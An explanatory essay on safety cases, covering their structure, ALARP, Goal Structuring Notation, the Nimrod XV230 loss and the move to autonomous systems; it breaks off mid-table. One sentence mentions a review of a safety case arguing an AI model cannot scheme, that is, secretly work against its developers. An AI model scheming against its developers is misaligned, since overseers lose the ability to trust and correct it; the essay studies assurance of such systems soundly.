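# Keeping safety cases fit for purpose as systems become more autonomous, AI-based and interconnected

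## What is a safety case, and what does it take for granted?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, aircraft, warships and some medical devices. In several of these industries, particularly in the United Kingdom, the authorities require one before they approve a new system. The method was developed for machines whose makers knew what was inside them and where they would run, and seldom changed them. Driverless vehicles, software that learns from data, and equipment that relies on other organisations' equipment fit that description poorly.

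### Claims, arguments and evidence

Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, did much to give the method its present form. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) asks for a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The system can be a network of pipes, a software configuration or a set of operating procedures. It has to be "acceptably" safe because nobody can reach absolute safety, so the author must compare the system with a stated notion of tolerable risk. The argument must name a context because almost anything is dangerous if misused, and Kelly gives the example of a house brick.

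In *Safety cases*, a 2026 guide for its inspectors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the author can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for instance that nuclear fuel "maintains its integrity as a barrier to fission product release". An argument explains how the evidence supports the claim. Evidence consists of facts, such as calculations, test results, operating records and data on how well people perform a task. ONR does not require a particular layout or vocabulary, as long as an inspector can follow the reasoning from claim to evidence.

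Kelly says all three are needed, because an argument is unfounded without evidence, and the evidence in turn needs an argument to explain it. In the safety cases he had reviewed, the argument was often neglected. Engineers would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace how small failures combine into a large one) without explaining how they related to safety.

A safety case is also different from the report that records it. The UK Ministry of Defence separates the two in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of its guidance for people who buy and manage military equipment. It treats the safety case as the whole body of argument and evidence, which the project team keeps up to date for as long as the equipment exists. The safety case report summarises that body at one moment, such as the start of trials or entry into service. According to the ministry,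 officials can sign the report but cannot approve the underlying body of evidence. A report may also conclude that the equipment is not safe enough, which ASEMS treats as a valid result.

People often use "safety case" for both the argument and the document that presents it, usually without harm. But as Kelly points out, an organisation can have a document titled "Safety Case" and still have no safety case, because the document contains no convincing argument. Regulators still worry about this. In June 2026, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced simpler guidance, intended to make safety cases once again practical documents that operators use to run their plants, rather than documents they produce mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

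### From rulebooks to arguments

Safety cases developed in response to three industrial disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the fire in the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough factory in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and the offshore oil and rail industries followed after the accidents of the late 1980s.

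Kelly writes that at the time of the Piper Alpha disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both industries had safety standards and people were concerned about safety. But the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about it systematically and thoroughly. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management*, a summary for hospital managers, similarly concludes from inquiries in the oil, nuclear and rail industries that measuring outcomes and complying with regulatory standards had not been enough.

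Under a prescriptive rulebook, the regulator sets requirements, such as a construction code, and the operator claims safety by meeting them. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to argue that the system is safe. The two approaches are closer than they sound, because Kelly describes prescriptive requirements as a third party's expression of a safety argument, meaning that the people who wrote a code have already reasoned that anything built to it will be safe to some degree. Their reasoning works well for the kinds of machine they had in mind. Nobody has yet done that reasoning for a new kind of machine, so a builder who complies with every applicable rule may still have shown very little about its safety. Safety cases also have to address any rules that apply, so in practice most of them combine the two approaches.

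According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the explicit use of safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, but their conceptual basis dates from the 1990s, when researchers at York and at the consultancy Adelard worked out how to structure the arguments.

### How safe is acceptable?

Many safety cases adopt the British legal test that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the test to its new staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner of a risk weighs it against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a safety measure only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

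The comparison therefore favours safety, and a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than the benefit it brings. In HSE's two deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate. There is no formula for the cases in between, but the larger the initial risk, the greater the disproportion an owner has to show.

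Inspectors rarely do this calculation. They usually compare the employer's precautions with recognised good practice. Where good practice does not settle the matter, as can happen with a new technology, they weigh risk against sacrifice directly, sometimes by converting both into money.

Risks that are ALARP will still cause some harm, which HSE calls an uncomfortable but inescapable thought. A claim that a risk is ALARP can also go out of date even if the machine has not changed. If researchers find that a hazard is worse than anyone supposed, or if a cheap new safeguard comes on the market, a precaution that nobody could reasonably demand last year may become obligatory.

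### A shuttle bus

In an invented example used below, an airport runs a shuttle bus between its terminal and a car park. The bus has a trained driver and travels on a private service road at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. The operator's top claim is that the bus is acceptably safe for carrying passengers on this route.

Before supporting the claim, the operator has to define its terms, as Hawkins does in a worked example about an insulin pump. "The shuttle bus" means a vehicle that matches a particular design document, and "this route" means the road on a particular map. "Acceptably safe" means that the operator has reduced the risk from every known hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and the operator has listed three.

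| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The bus is heading for a person in the road and does not slow down | Drivers notice people in the road and stop for them | Results of each driver's assessed drive on the route |
| The bus needs more room to stop than it has | From 30 km/h, a full bus stops within 12 metres once the driver brakes | Report of brake tests with a loaded bus, on dry and wet road |
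| The bus moves with a door open | The bus cannot pull away until the doors are shut | Test of the interlock, a switch that cuts power to the wheels while a door is open |

A real case would have many more rows and several kinds of evidence in each, but the pattern would be the same.

To explain how a brake test report can support a claim about future journeys, most safety engineers use a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out in the 1950s. Hawkins lists its six elements. The *claim* is the conclusion, here that the bus stops within 12 metres. The *data* are the measured stopping distances. The *warrant* is the reason the data support the claim, in this case that a bus in daily service brakes like the bus on the test track. *Backing* is evidence that the warrant is sound, such as workshop records of how slowly the brake pads wear. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the claim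 would fail, such as ice on the road. The *qualifier* states how strongly the author means the claim, for example "almost always".

Arguments of this sort are mostly inductive. The evidence makes the conclusion probable but does not prove it, because the conclusion also covers cases that nobody has examined. ASEMS ranks deductive arguments first, where the conclusion is already implicit in the evidence, then inductive arguments, then appeals to expert judgement or custom. The brake claim rests on induction, while the claim about drivers depends more on the judgement of the examiner who sat beside them.

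### Drawing the argument

Prose can obscure a safety case's argument. Kelly reprints a passage from a real industrial safety case with so many cross-references that the argument is hard to find. Researchers at York, influenced by Toulmin, devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to make the structure of such arguments visible. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, maintains the current rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

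In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and drawn as a rectangle. A parallelogram holds the strategy, a short description of how lower claims together support a higher one. A circle holds a "solution", which is a reference to evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to the context in which the claim applies. The diagram for the shuttle bus would have one rectangle at the top, a parallelogram below it reading "argue over each hazard on the list", then three rectangles in a row with a circle under each. The map and the design document would sit beside the top claim as context.

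Two of the rules matter when a system changes. First, context and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches them, so the map beside the top claim also applies to the brake claim. Second, GSN defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and the conclusion holds only if that statement is true.

SCSC warns that drawing an argument in the notation does not establish that the argument is true, and leaves readers to decide whether the support is adequate. The six basic shapes also include none for Toulmin's rebuttals, but the 2021 edition added a way to draw challenges to a claim.

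Hawkins also distinguishes risk arguments from confidence arguments. A risk argument shows how the operator controls each hazard, and everything in it must play a direct part in the chain of causes that leads to the hazard. The braking distance therefore belongs in the risk argument. The calibration certificate for the instrument that measured the distance is a reason to trust the brake test, but its absence could not directly cause the vehicle to hit anyone. It belongs in a confidence argument, which is kept separate and attached to the risk argument at a marked point. The reasons for believing that there are only three hazards also belong in a confidence argument, which has to describe who searched for hazards, by what method, and who checked their work.

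Authors commonly mix the two kinds. In Hawkins's experience, this produces a large and often rambling argument in which the reader loses sight of the risks. He connects this habit with the failings of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. He also wants a separate operational argument, supported by evidence that becomes available only once the system is running. For the bus, that evidence might be the workshop's record of brake inspections.

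### Five assumptions

The bus case is persuasive, as far as it goes, because of several things that it never mentions.

1. A human makes the hard decisions. The evidence against hitting a pedestrian concerns the drivers and hardly touches the bus. Nobody has written down what should happen when a child runs after a rolling suitcase. The operator relies on an adult to work it out, and a short assessed drive is enough only because examiners know a great deal already about what people who drive competently for half an hour can do the rest of the time.

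2. Engineers can specify the behaviour they want. "Stops within 12 metres" and "cannot pull away with a door open" are statements that a tester can find true or false.

3. Evidence can be had before use. The operator can finish the brake tests on an empty road before the first passenger boards, and an empty road is a fair stand-in for a busy one as far as brakes are concerned.

4. The system has a clear boundary. It consists of a bus, a driver and a road, all under one operator. No other company's computer tells the bus where to go.

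5. The system changes rarely. A brake test describes the bus on the day of the test. It is evidence about next winter because mechanics replace worn parts with the same parts and the road stays where it is.

No real safety case ever satisfied all five, and the people who developed the method acknowledged this. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid observe that engineers typically write the first version before the system has run, so they have to argue from predicted behaviour. This makes revision "almost inevitable" even if neither the system nor the regulations change. Britain's 1994 railway regulations already required the author of a safety case to revise it whenever appropriate. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, quoted by Habli and colleagues, wanted work on the safety case to continue "throughout the lifetime of the system".

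Current guidance is more detailed. ASEMS lists the events that should prompt a revision, including repairs that affect safety, a new role for the equipment, news of an accident, and use beyond the intended design life. It also warns that systems once considered safe can become unsafe over time. ONR expects a nuclear operator to maintain its safety case actively and also to review it comprehensively at least every ten years, unless the operator can justify a longer gap.

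System boundaries were never completely clear either. A warship contains subsystems with their own safety cases, which the ministry wants project teams to reconcile with the case for the whole ship. A nuclear operator has to consider its neighbours and its supplies of power and water. Humans also did not make every important decision. One of Kelly's textbook examples relies on a protection system that prevents the breach of physical barriers around a hazard. But such a system has a narrow function, and engineers can say in advance what it should do.

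The five assumptions are therefore best understood as approximations that upkeep made tolerable. Where upkeep worked, it did so because significant changes were usually recognisable events, such as a mid-life refit or a decision to keep an old reactor running, and engineers had time to examine each one. A major review every ten years suits a reactor but would help little with software that its maker alters every few weeks.

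When one of these assumptions fails, the document can look unchanged even though its conclusion no longer follows. Suppose the airport opens a second car park and extends the bus route down a ramp to reach it. Somebody replaces the map but leaves the brake report in the file. Every figure in the report is still correct, but the tests took place on level ground, and a full bus on a wet slope needs more than 12 metres to stop. The figures therefore no longer justify the conclusion. Similarly, if the airport replaced the driver with a computer, the records of the assessed drives would still be accurate, but they would describe people who no longer drive the bus.

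A careful engineer could catch the problem with the ramp. In GSN, a new map calls every claim beneath it into question, and Kelly and McDermid would have the engineer check each one and decide whether the change really affects it. In one of their examples, operating experience casts doubt on an analysis of how components fail. That undermines the claim about component reliability, then the estimate of how often the system will fail, and finally the claim that the system is acceptably safe. To trace these effects, the engineer must be able to find out what the original argument relied on. For the bus, the engineer needs a written record that the test track was flat. Kelly and McDermid found that many existing safety cases had no such records. The context was "assumed knowledge", the assumptions were implicit, and working out what a change had undermined took a good deal of investigation.

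## How have safety cases failed, and is there evidence that they work?

A safety case can fail even when the system fits those five assumptions fairly well. The best-known example is the safety case for a military aircraft with a human crew, a single operator and a design that engineers had known for decades. It listed the hazard that later destroyed one of the fleet, but nobody had assessed that hazard properly.

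### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod MR2 was a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, one of them, XV230, caught fire while supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into its loss, described what happened in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil industry. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received two warnings almost at once, one of them of fire in the bomb bay. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute, and within two minutes a crew member reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the Nimrod exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people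 on board. The crew could not have fought the fire, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishing system.

The heat came from the cross-feed duct. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), this pipe carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. It was at about 400 degrees and ran close to fuel pipes through the bottom of a bay in the fuselage.

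Haddon-Cave published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames design decisions from three decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added more hot-air ducting in about 1979 and made the mid-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. He thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in the bay and caught fire on the hot pipework.

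### How the safety case passed over the hazard

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft, so the Nimrod's safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft. The manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work. A project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

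BAE Systems listed the danger of a fire caused by the duct as Hazard H73 but did not finish assessing it. When the company handed over its work in 2004, 40 per cent of the hazards were still "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company's representatives gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team then classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

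There was also a warning in November 2004, a few months before the project team finished, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, the project team's former leader, accepted at the inquest into the deaths that people had made mistakes in the hazard assessment. He called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe.

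Several experienced organisations overlooked this because most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying successfully for 30 years. In Toulmin's terms, their data were those flights, and their warrant was that future flights would resemble past ones. That warrant was weak because the aircraft were ageing, the RAF was flying them harder in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and the permanent refuelling equipment had existed for only about half of those 30 years.

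The ministry was also distracted. Its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20 per cent in five years, and a chapter of the review, reproduced as UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, lists repeated reorganisations, including staff cuts of 20 to 40 per cent that began in 2002.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. Nobody can test that judgement, but the entry for H73 makes it believable, because the engineers had already found the hazard and needed only to finish analysing it. The entry also counts against the safety case, because the sign-off led the people responsible to believe they had dealt with the hazard. Without a safety case, it would have remained an unanswered question about an old aircraft.

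### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave later told a nuclear industry conference that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). None of the operators and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had helped to write the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

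Some of the dozen general shortcomings he lists concern the commercial arrangements more than the engineering. Consultants wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices, and might never have seen the aircraft. They tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they described old aircraft as designed, ignoring wear. Auditors paid more attention to whether the consultants had followed the procedure than to whether the argument was good.

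Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began publishing its report in 2001, had heard similar criticism. One former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened on the ground. The Nimrod team was working in the years just after that report, so criticism alone had evidently changed little.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them, but to rename them "Risk Cases". The new name was meant to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. Following advice from Kelly and McDermid, he wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where more work was needed. For an old system, he also wanted them to start from how people operate it now rather than try to reconstruct the case that should have been written when it was new.

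His Risk Cases had to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. "Home-grown" meant that the regulator and the armed services would write and maintain them rather than leave them to industry, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. He also proposed replacing the ministry's definition, which asked for a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case", with the modest "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

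Each remedy addresses something that went wrong with the Nimrod, and the government accepted nearly all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. His new name for safety cases did not last, and the ministry's 2024 guidance still uses the old one. Some of the remedies also have drawbacks. A succinct document is easier to read, but its author has to decide what to leave out, and in 2004 the people making such decisions thought H73 was tolerable. A manufacturer may have a motive to declare its product safe, but it also knows the design better than its customer does. Haddon-Cave based his proposals on a close study of one failure, and he did not have data on whether safety cases written in his way prevent more accidents.

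### Is the method at fault, or the practice?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases in several papers. Hawkins groups her objections under three headings, which overlap with Haddon-Cave's.

The most serious problem is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and overlooking evidence against it. An engineer asked to show that the airport's drivers stop for pedestrians will collect the records of drivers who passed their assessment. That engineer is less likely to ask what happens in fog than one asked to find out how the bus might hit somebody.

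Leveson also objects to engineers writing the safety case after they have finished the design, when changes are expensive and managers want to hear that the design is safe. Finally, she objects that many organisations treat the safety case as paperwork, a worry that Kelly and ONR share.

Defenders of safety cases reply that much of this criticism describes bad practice. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, and the method's founders had asked for the opposite. But the three call confirmation bias a credible concern. Hawkins thinks the existing notations are good enough and that engineers need to apply them better, which for him includes deliberately looking for challenges to each claim as they write it.

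This reply works for late and bureaucratic safety cases, since an organisation can start early and involve the people who do the work. It works less well for confirmation bias, which safety cases encourage by having the author start from the conclusion and look for support. Haddon-Cave criticised Goal Structuring Notation for this, warning that it can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers can counteract the bias, but only by adding something to the basic method.

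If every good result counts in favour of safety cases and every bad one is blamed on misuse, no accident could be evidence against them. Regulators impose the method on ordinary organisations with deadlines and budgets, so the fair test is how well it works there. Hawkins himself writes that ineffective uses greatly outnumber good ones. He also cites Haddon-Cave's finding that the ministry had clearly defined the purpose of safety cases but offered little guidance on how to write one. If most users get a method wrong, the people who teach and require it are partly responsible.

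### What researchers have measured

Nobody has shown conclusively that safety cases reduce accidents. Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, give two reasons. Industries use safety cases mainly to prevent catastrophes, which are so rare that there is little data on them. Practice also varies a great deal, and people seldom state which benefit they expect or how safety cases should produce it. Regulators and companies have therefore adopted safety cases largely because they seem like a good idea.

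Catastrophic accidents are so rare that a clean record is only weak evidence that a safety case helped. Suppose a fleet of aircraft has one catastrophic accident every 20 years on average, and a safety case would halve that rate. The chance of 20 years without an accident is then about 37 per cent without a safety case and about 61 per cent with one. To detect the improvement by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need to follow nearly fifty fleets with safety cases and as many without for 20 years.

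Medicine could have provided an easier test of whether safety cases work, because patients are harmed often enough for statistics to be useful. In response to many reported incidents with infusion pumps, the US Food and Drug Administration drafted guidance in 2010 recommending that each application to sell a new pump include a safety case. It finalised the guidance in 2014. Sujan and Habli wrote in 2021 that nobody had evaluated the effect on patients.

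The fullest attempt to collect what is known is a NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it may concern other properties, such as security. The authors extracted seven claims from the literature and from interviews:

1. Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
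2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
4. They organise information more effectively.
5. They address the challenges of certifying modern systems.
6. They offer an efficient route to certification.
7. They give organisations a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

None of these is an explicit claim that fewer people get hurt, and the first is close to circular. Several describe benefits to companies and regulators, which may be real but are different from safety. The support for the claims is also thin. Habli and colleagues point out that it comes entirely from published literature, very little of it systematic, and from practitioners' accounts of their own work.

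Other research has similar limits. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed practice in six British industries. They suggested that hospitals use safety cases to set out their risks rather than as a regulatory test of acceptable safety, and called for research on effectiveness and cost. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on interviews with nine practitioners and experts. Such studies are a good way to learn how people use safety cases and what they find frustrating, but people who have spent months writing one are poorly placed to judge whether it prevented an accident.

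Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, tried to turn broad claims about safety cases into testable hypotheses. Each hypothesis is that a given form of argument provides more of some kind of value, for some person, than a given alternative. For example, one might be that a GSN diagram gives a regulator a better understanding of a braking system than a table of hazards does. An experimenter could test that in an afternoon by giving the diagram to one group of regulators and the table to another.

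Habli and colleagues welcome this but think it leaves out too much. The standard form omits the type of system and the setting, both of which could change the answer. They also find that the many small hypotheses do not together explain what safety cases do.

They call hypotheses of this sort variance theories, because each describes how one property varies with another, such as awareness of risk with the use of safety cases. They want researchers to develop process theories as well, which explain the steps by which a safety case changes what people do. In a process theory for the shuttle bus, an engineer might write down the claim that drivers notice people in the road, realise that every assessed drive took place in clear weather, and tell the operator, who then suspends the service in fog. A researcher can look for each of those steps in drafts, minutes and operating procedures without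 waiting for a collision.

A process theory can also help locate a failure. In the Nimrod safety case, the first step worked, since somebody wrote down hazard H73. The later steps failed because the analysts did not finish their work, the adviser did not read the reports and the project team did not ask questions.

Controlled trials would be better still, but they are hardly feasible. A fair trial would need two teams to build the same system, one with a safety case and one without, and no senior manager is likely to pay for that. If researchers simplified the setting enough to control it, they could lose the influences that matter most, such as a demanding regulator. They also cannot compare a safety case with doing nothing, because a safety case always changes something, even if it only takes money that the company could have spent on another safety activity. Habli and colleagues therefore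 ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives and, if so, where, when and how, rather than whether they work.

They sketch a study of this kind for aircraft software. It would compare a safety case, a detailed log of hazards and the records that the existing software standard requires. Researchers would use interviews, surveys and observation to find out how well the engineers understood how software failures lead to hazards, and would then count safety events caused by software over five years. They admit that this would be expensive and suggest observing single projects closely as a more practical start. They warn that without such work the field "risks a crisis of legitimacy".

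### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have looked mainly at the quality of safety cases, which is easier to observe than their effect. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of literature for published safety arguments with recorded defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt a claim or its support. It often found partial safety cases that mentioned no doubts. Even counting the research team's own arguments, it ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers. Companies may record more doubts in private documents, but students and newcomers learn from the published examples.

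Reviewers often fail to catch what a safety case's authors miss. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which argues for using language models as reviewers, summarises why. Reviewers can spend much of their time on "industrial archaeology", working out what the argument and evidence are, and may then comment on the presentation rather than the reasoning. In 2026, however, external reviewers found faults in a Google DeepMind safety case which argued that an AI model was incapable of scheming, that is, of secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved doubts. Reviews like this one show that outsiders can find faults in an argument, but they do not measure whether correcting those faults makes anyone safer.

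*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* examines the benefits more directly, through a case study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. According to the paper, researchers rarely measure these benefits because assurance cases often contain proprietary information. A study of one accelerator's reliability provides little evidence about accident rates elsewhere, but it is the kind of close observation that Habli and colleagues recommended.

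Researchers have also tried to measure confidence in the arguments, with little success. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for expressing that confidence as a number and found that all 12 could give implausible results (reported in Rushby, 2017).

The lack of a process theory has become a practical problem now that software can draft safety cases. In a talk, Bloomfield (2025), one of the founders of the method, asked whether AI would write them any better than people do, and what human authors add. He also distinguished between people who produce a good assurance case because they struggle with it and people who do so despite the struggle. If engineers come to understand their system through the struggle, automating it would remove that benefit, but if the struggle is mostly clerical, automation would save money without reducing safety. Habli and colleagues had raised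 the same possibility four years earlier, and proposed watching engineers at work to find out.

### The case for prescriptive standards

The main alternative to a safety case is a prescriptive standard, and aviation software has relied on one for decades. The current version, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, 33 of which require the work to be checked by people who didn't do it. The least critical software it covers must meet only 26. One objective is that each high-level requirement should be accurate, unambiguous and sufficiently detailed.

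Rushby (2016) knew of no aircraft incident caused by a mistake in turning software requirements into working code. Several incidents had resulted from faults in the requirements themselves, which separate standards cover.

A fixed list has other advantages. The company seeking approval does not choose the questions, so it has less freedom to build an argument around the answer it wants. Assessors can compare companies, and inexperienced teams benefit from lessons that others learned from accidents. Writing and reviewing a safety case takes much more skill and attention, and the Nimrod's suffered from a shortage of both. But a checklist might not have saved XV230, because BAE Systems had marked the unfinished hazards as open in its reports, and the people who signed did not read those reports carefully.

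The evidence for standards has the same weakness as the evidence for safety cases. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what it would mean for them to work. Aviation also has trained pilots, backup systems and thorough accident investigation, and nobody has separated their contribution from that of the software standard. But airlines have long flown with software built to the standard and have a good safety record, whereas supporters of safety cases have mostly described how the method ought to help.

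Any rulebook fits new kinds of machine badly, and DO-178C has the further problem that it lists the evidence engineers must produce without documenting the reasons for it. Rushby writes in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, "We don't really know why DO-178C works". Engineers therefore cannot easily predict whether it will keep working for unmanned or more autonomous aircraft. It is also slow to change, and the current version took ten years to produce. A safety case at least has to include its reasons, so engineers can check them when circumstances change.

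### Adding new technology to an unmeasured practice

According to the McDermid Square, a diagram in the ministry's 2007 safety standard, the less familiar a problem and its solution are, the more argument and evidence a safety case needs and the more independent its checking should be. In their sketch of a study, Habli and colleagues similarly hypothesise that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make almost no difference to the safety of conventional braking software on a piloted aircraft, but would reduce safety events in software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground. They also consider whether too much rigour could do harm, because formal mathematics can hide the doubts that are hardest to formalise.

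These guesses are plausible but unconfirmed, and AI developers are already acting on similar ones. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their risk management frameworks, although few use them so far and experts disagree about whether they suit AI systems. The method has a long history and sensible reasoning behind it, but no measured effect on accidents, so developers cannot assume that it worked well for aircraft and reactors and only needs to be adapted.

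Regulators could do more to find out whether safety cases work. An authority introducing them for a product with frequent minor incidents could require them from some manufacturers a year or two before others and compare the incident reports. It could also ask each company what it changed in its product's design or operation as a result of writing the safety case. A company that had changed nothing might already have had a very safe product, or it might have produced another document like the Nimrod's. An inspector could check which was true.

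## What changes when the machine makes the decisions?

When a computer replaces the driver, the airport shuttle becomes an autonomous system, one that can make decisions without direct human control. The operator has to replace the evidence from the assessed drives and find out what else the drivers were doing.

### What the driver did

People are good at pursuing goals that nobody has fully defined. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who sets out to drive from York to London will "fill in" the details on the way. The airport's drivers had to get passengers to the car park and back, and they worked out for themselves how long to wait for a latecomer and how much room to give a parked van. Engineers now have to decide these things in advance or build a machine that can decide them itself.

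The drivers also noticed things nobody had told them to look for, such as smoke from the terminal. They made trade-offs, such as not braking hard for a plastic bag because standing passengers might fall. They took over if the equipment malfunctioned, and they could refuse to set out on an icy morning.

A conventional safety case covers a given operating environment but often relies on a human to keep the system inside it, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather (Koopman and Widen, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). Koopman and Widen identify three other duties that designers have traditionally left to the driver: coping with an open world, fitting in with other road users and services, and respecting legal and ethical limits. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024) describes the human in older systems as the "final safety guard".

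A system can run safely without a driver. McDermid and colleagues mention London's Docklands Light Railway, an autonomous system with a good safety record. Barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, so it rarely needs the kind of judgement a driver uses on a street. The airport's private service road is somewhere between the railway and a street.

### Hazards without a fault

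Traditional safety analysis concentrates on things that break. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The implicit assumption, according to Koopman and Widen, is that a vehicle will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where that assumption fails because of a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology. One robotaxi, for example, drove into the back of an articulated bus it was following because its software tracked the front half and disregarded the back half. Another robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom a different car had thrown into its path. It stopped and lost track of the pedestrian. It then pulled over, which is sensible after many collisions but in this case dragged the person underneath.

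A cautious decision can also create a hazard. A robotaxi that cannot handle a situation safely sometimes stops where it is, which lowers the risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Koopman and Widen say nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person, but the delays still put people at risk.

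### Why the list of hazards stays incomplete

Too many different situations can arise on an open road for anyone to list them all. Koopman and Widen are particularly worried that hazards may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with many kinds of hazard that are each very rare.

Suppose the bus faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once a year on average. A five-year trial would probably reveal all of them. Now suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in a thousand years on average. The bus would still meet about ten surprises a year, but a five-year trial would reveal only about 50 kinds. If engineers fixed all 50, the bus would still meet about 9.95 surprises a year.

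Nobody knows how closely a particular road resembles the second case. Better tools can add to the list of known hazards. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had one language model invent unusual situations for a simulated machine and a second model criticise them. They found more hazards this way than with the older techniques they compared, but an engineer still can't tell from this how many remain.

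### The York guidance

The most detailed published method for writing a safety case for such a system comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages that run alongside an organisation's ordinary safety process. The first edition appeared in 2022, and version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the last stage.

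| Stage | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
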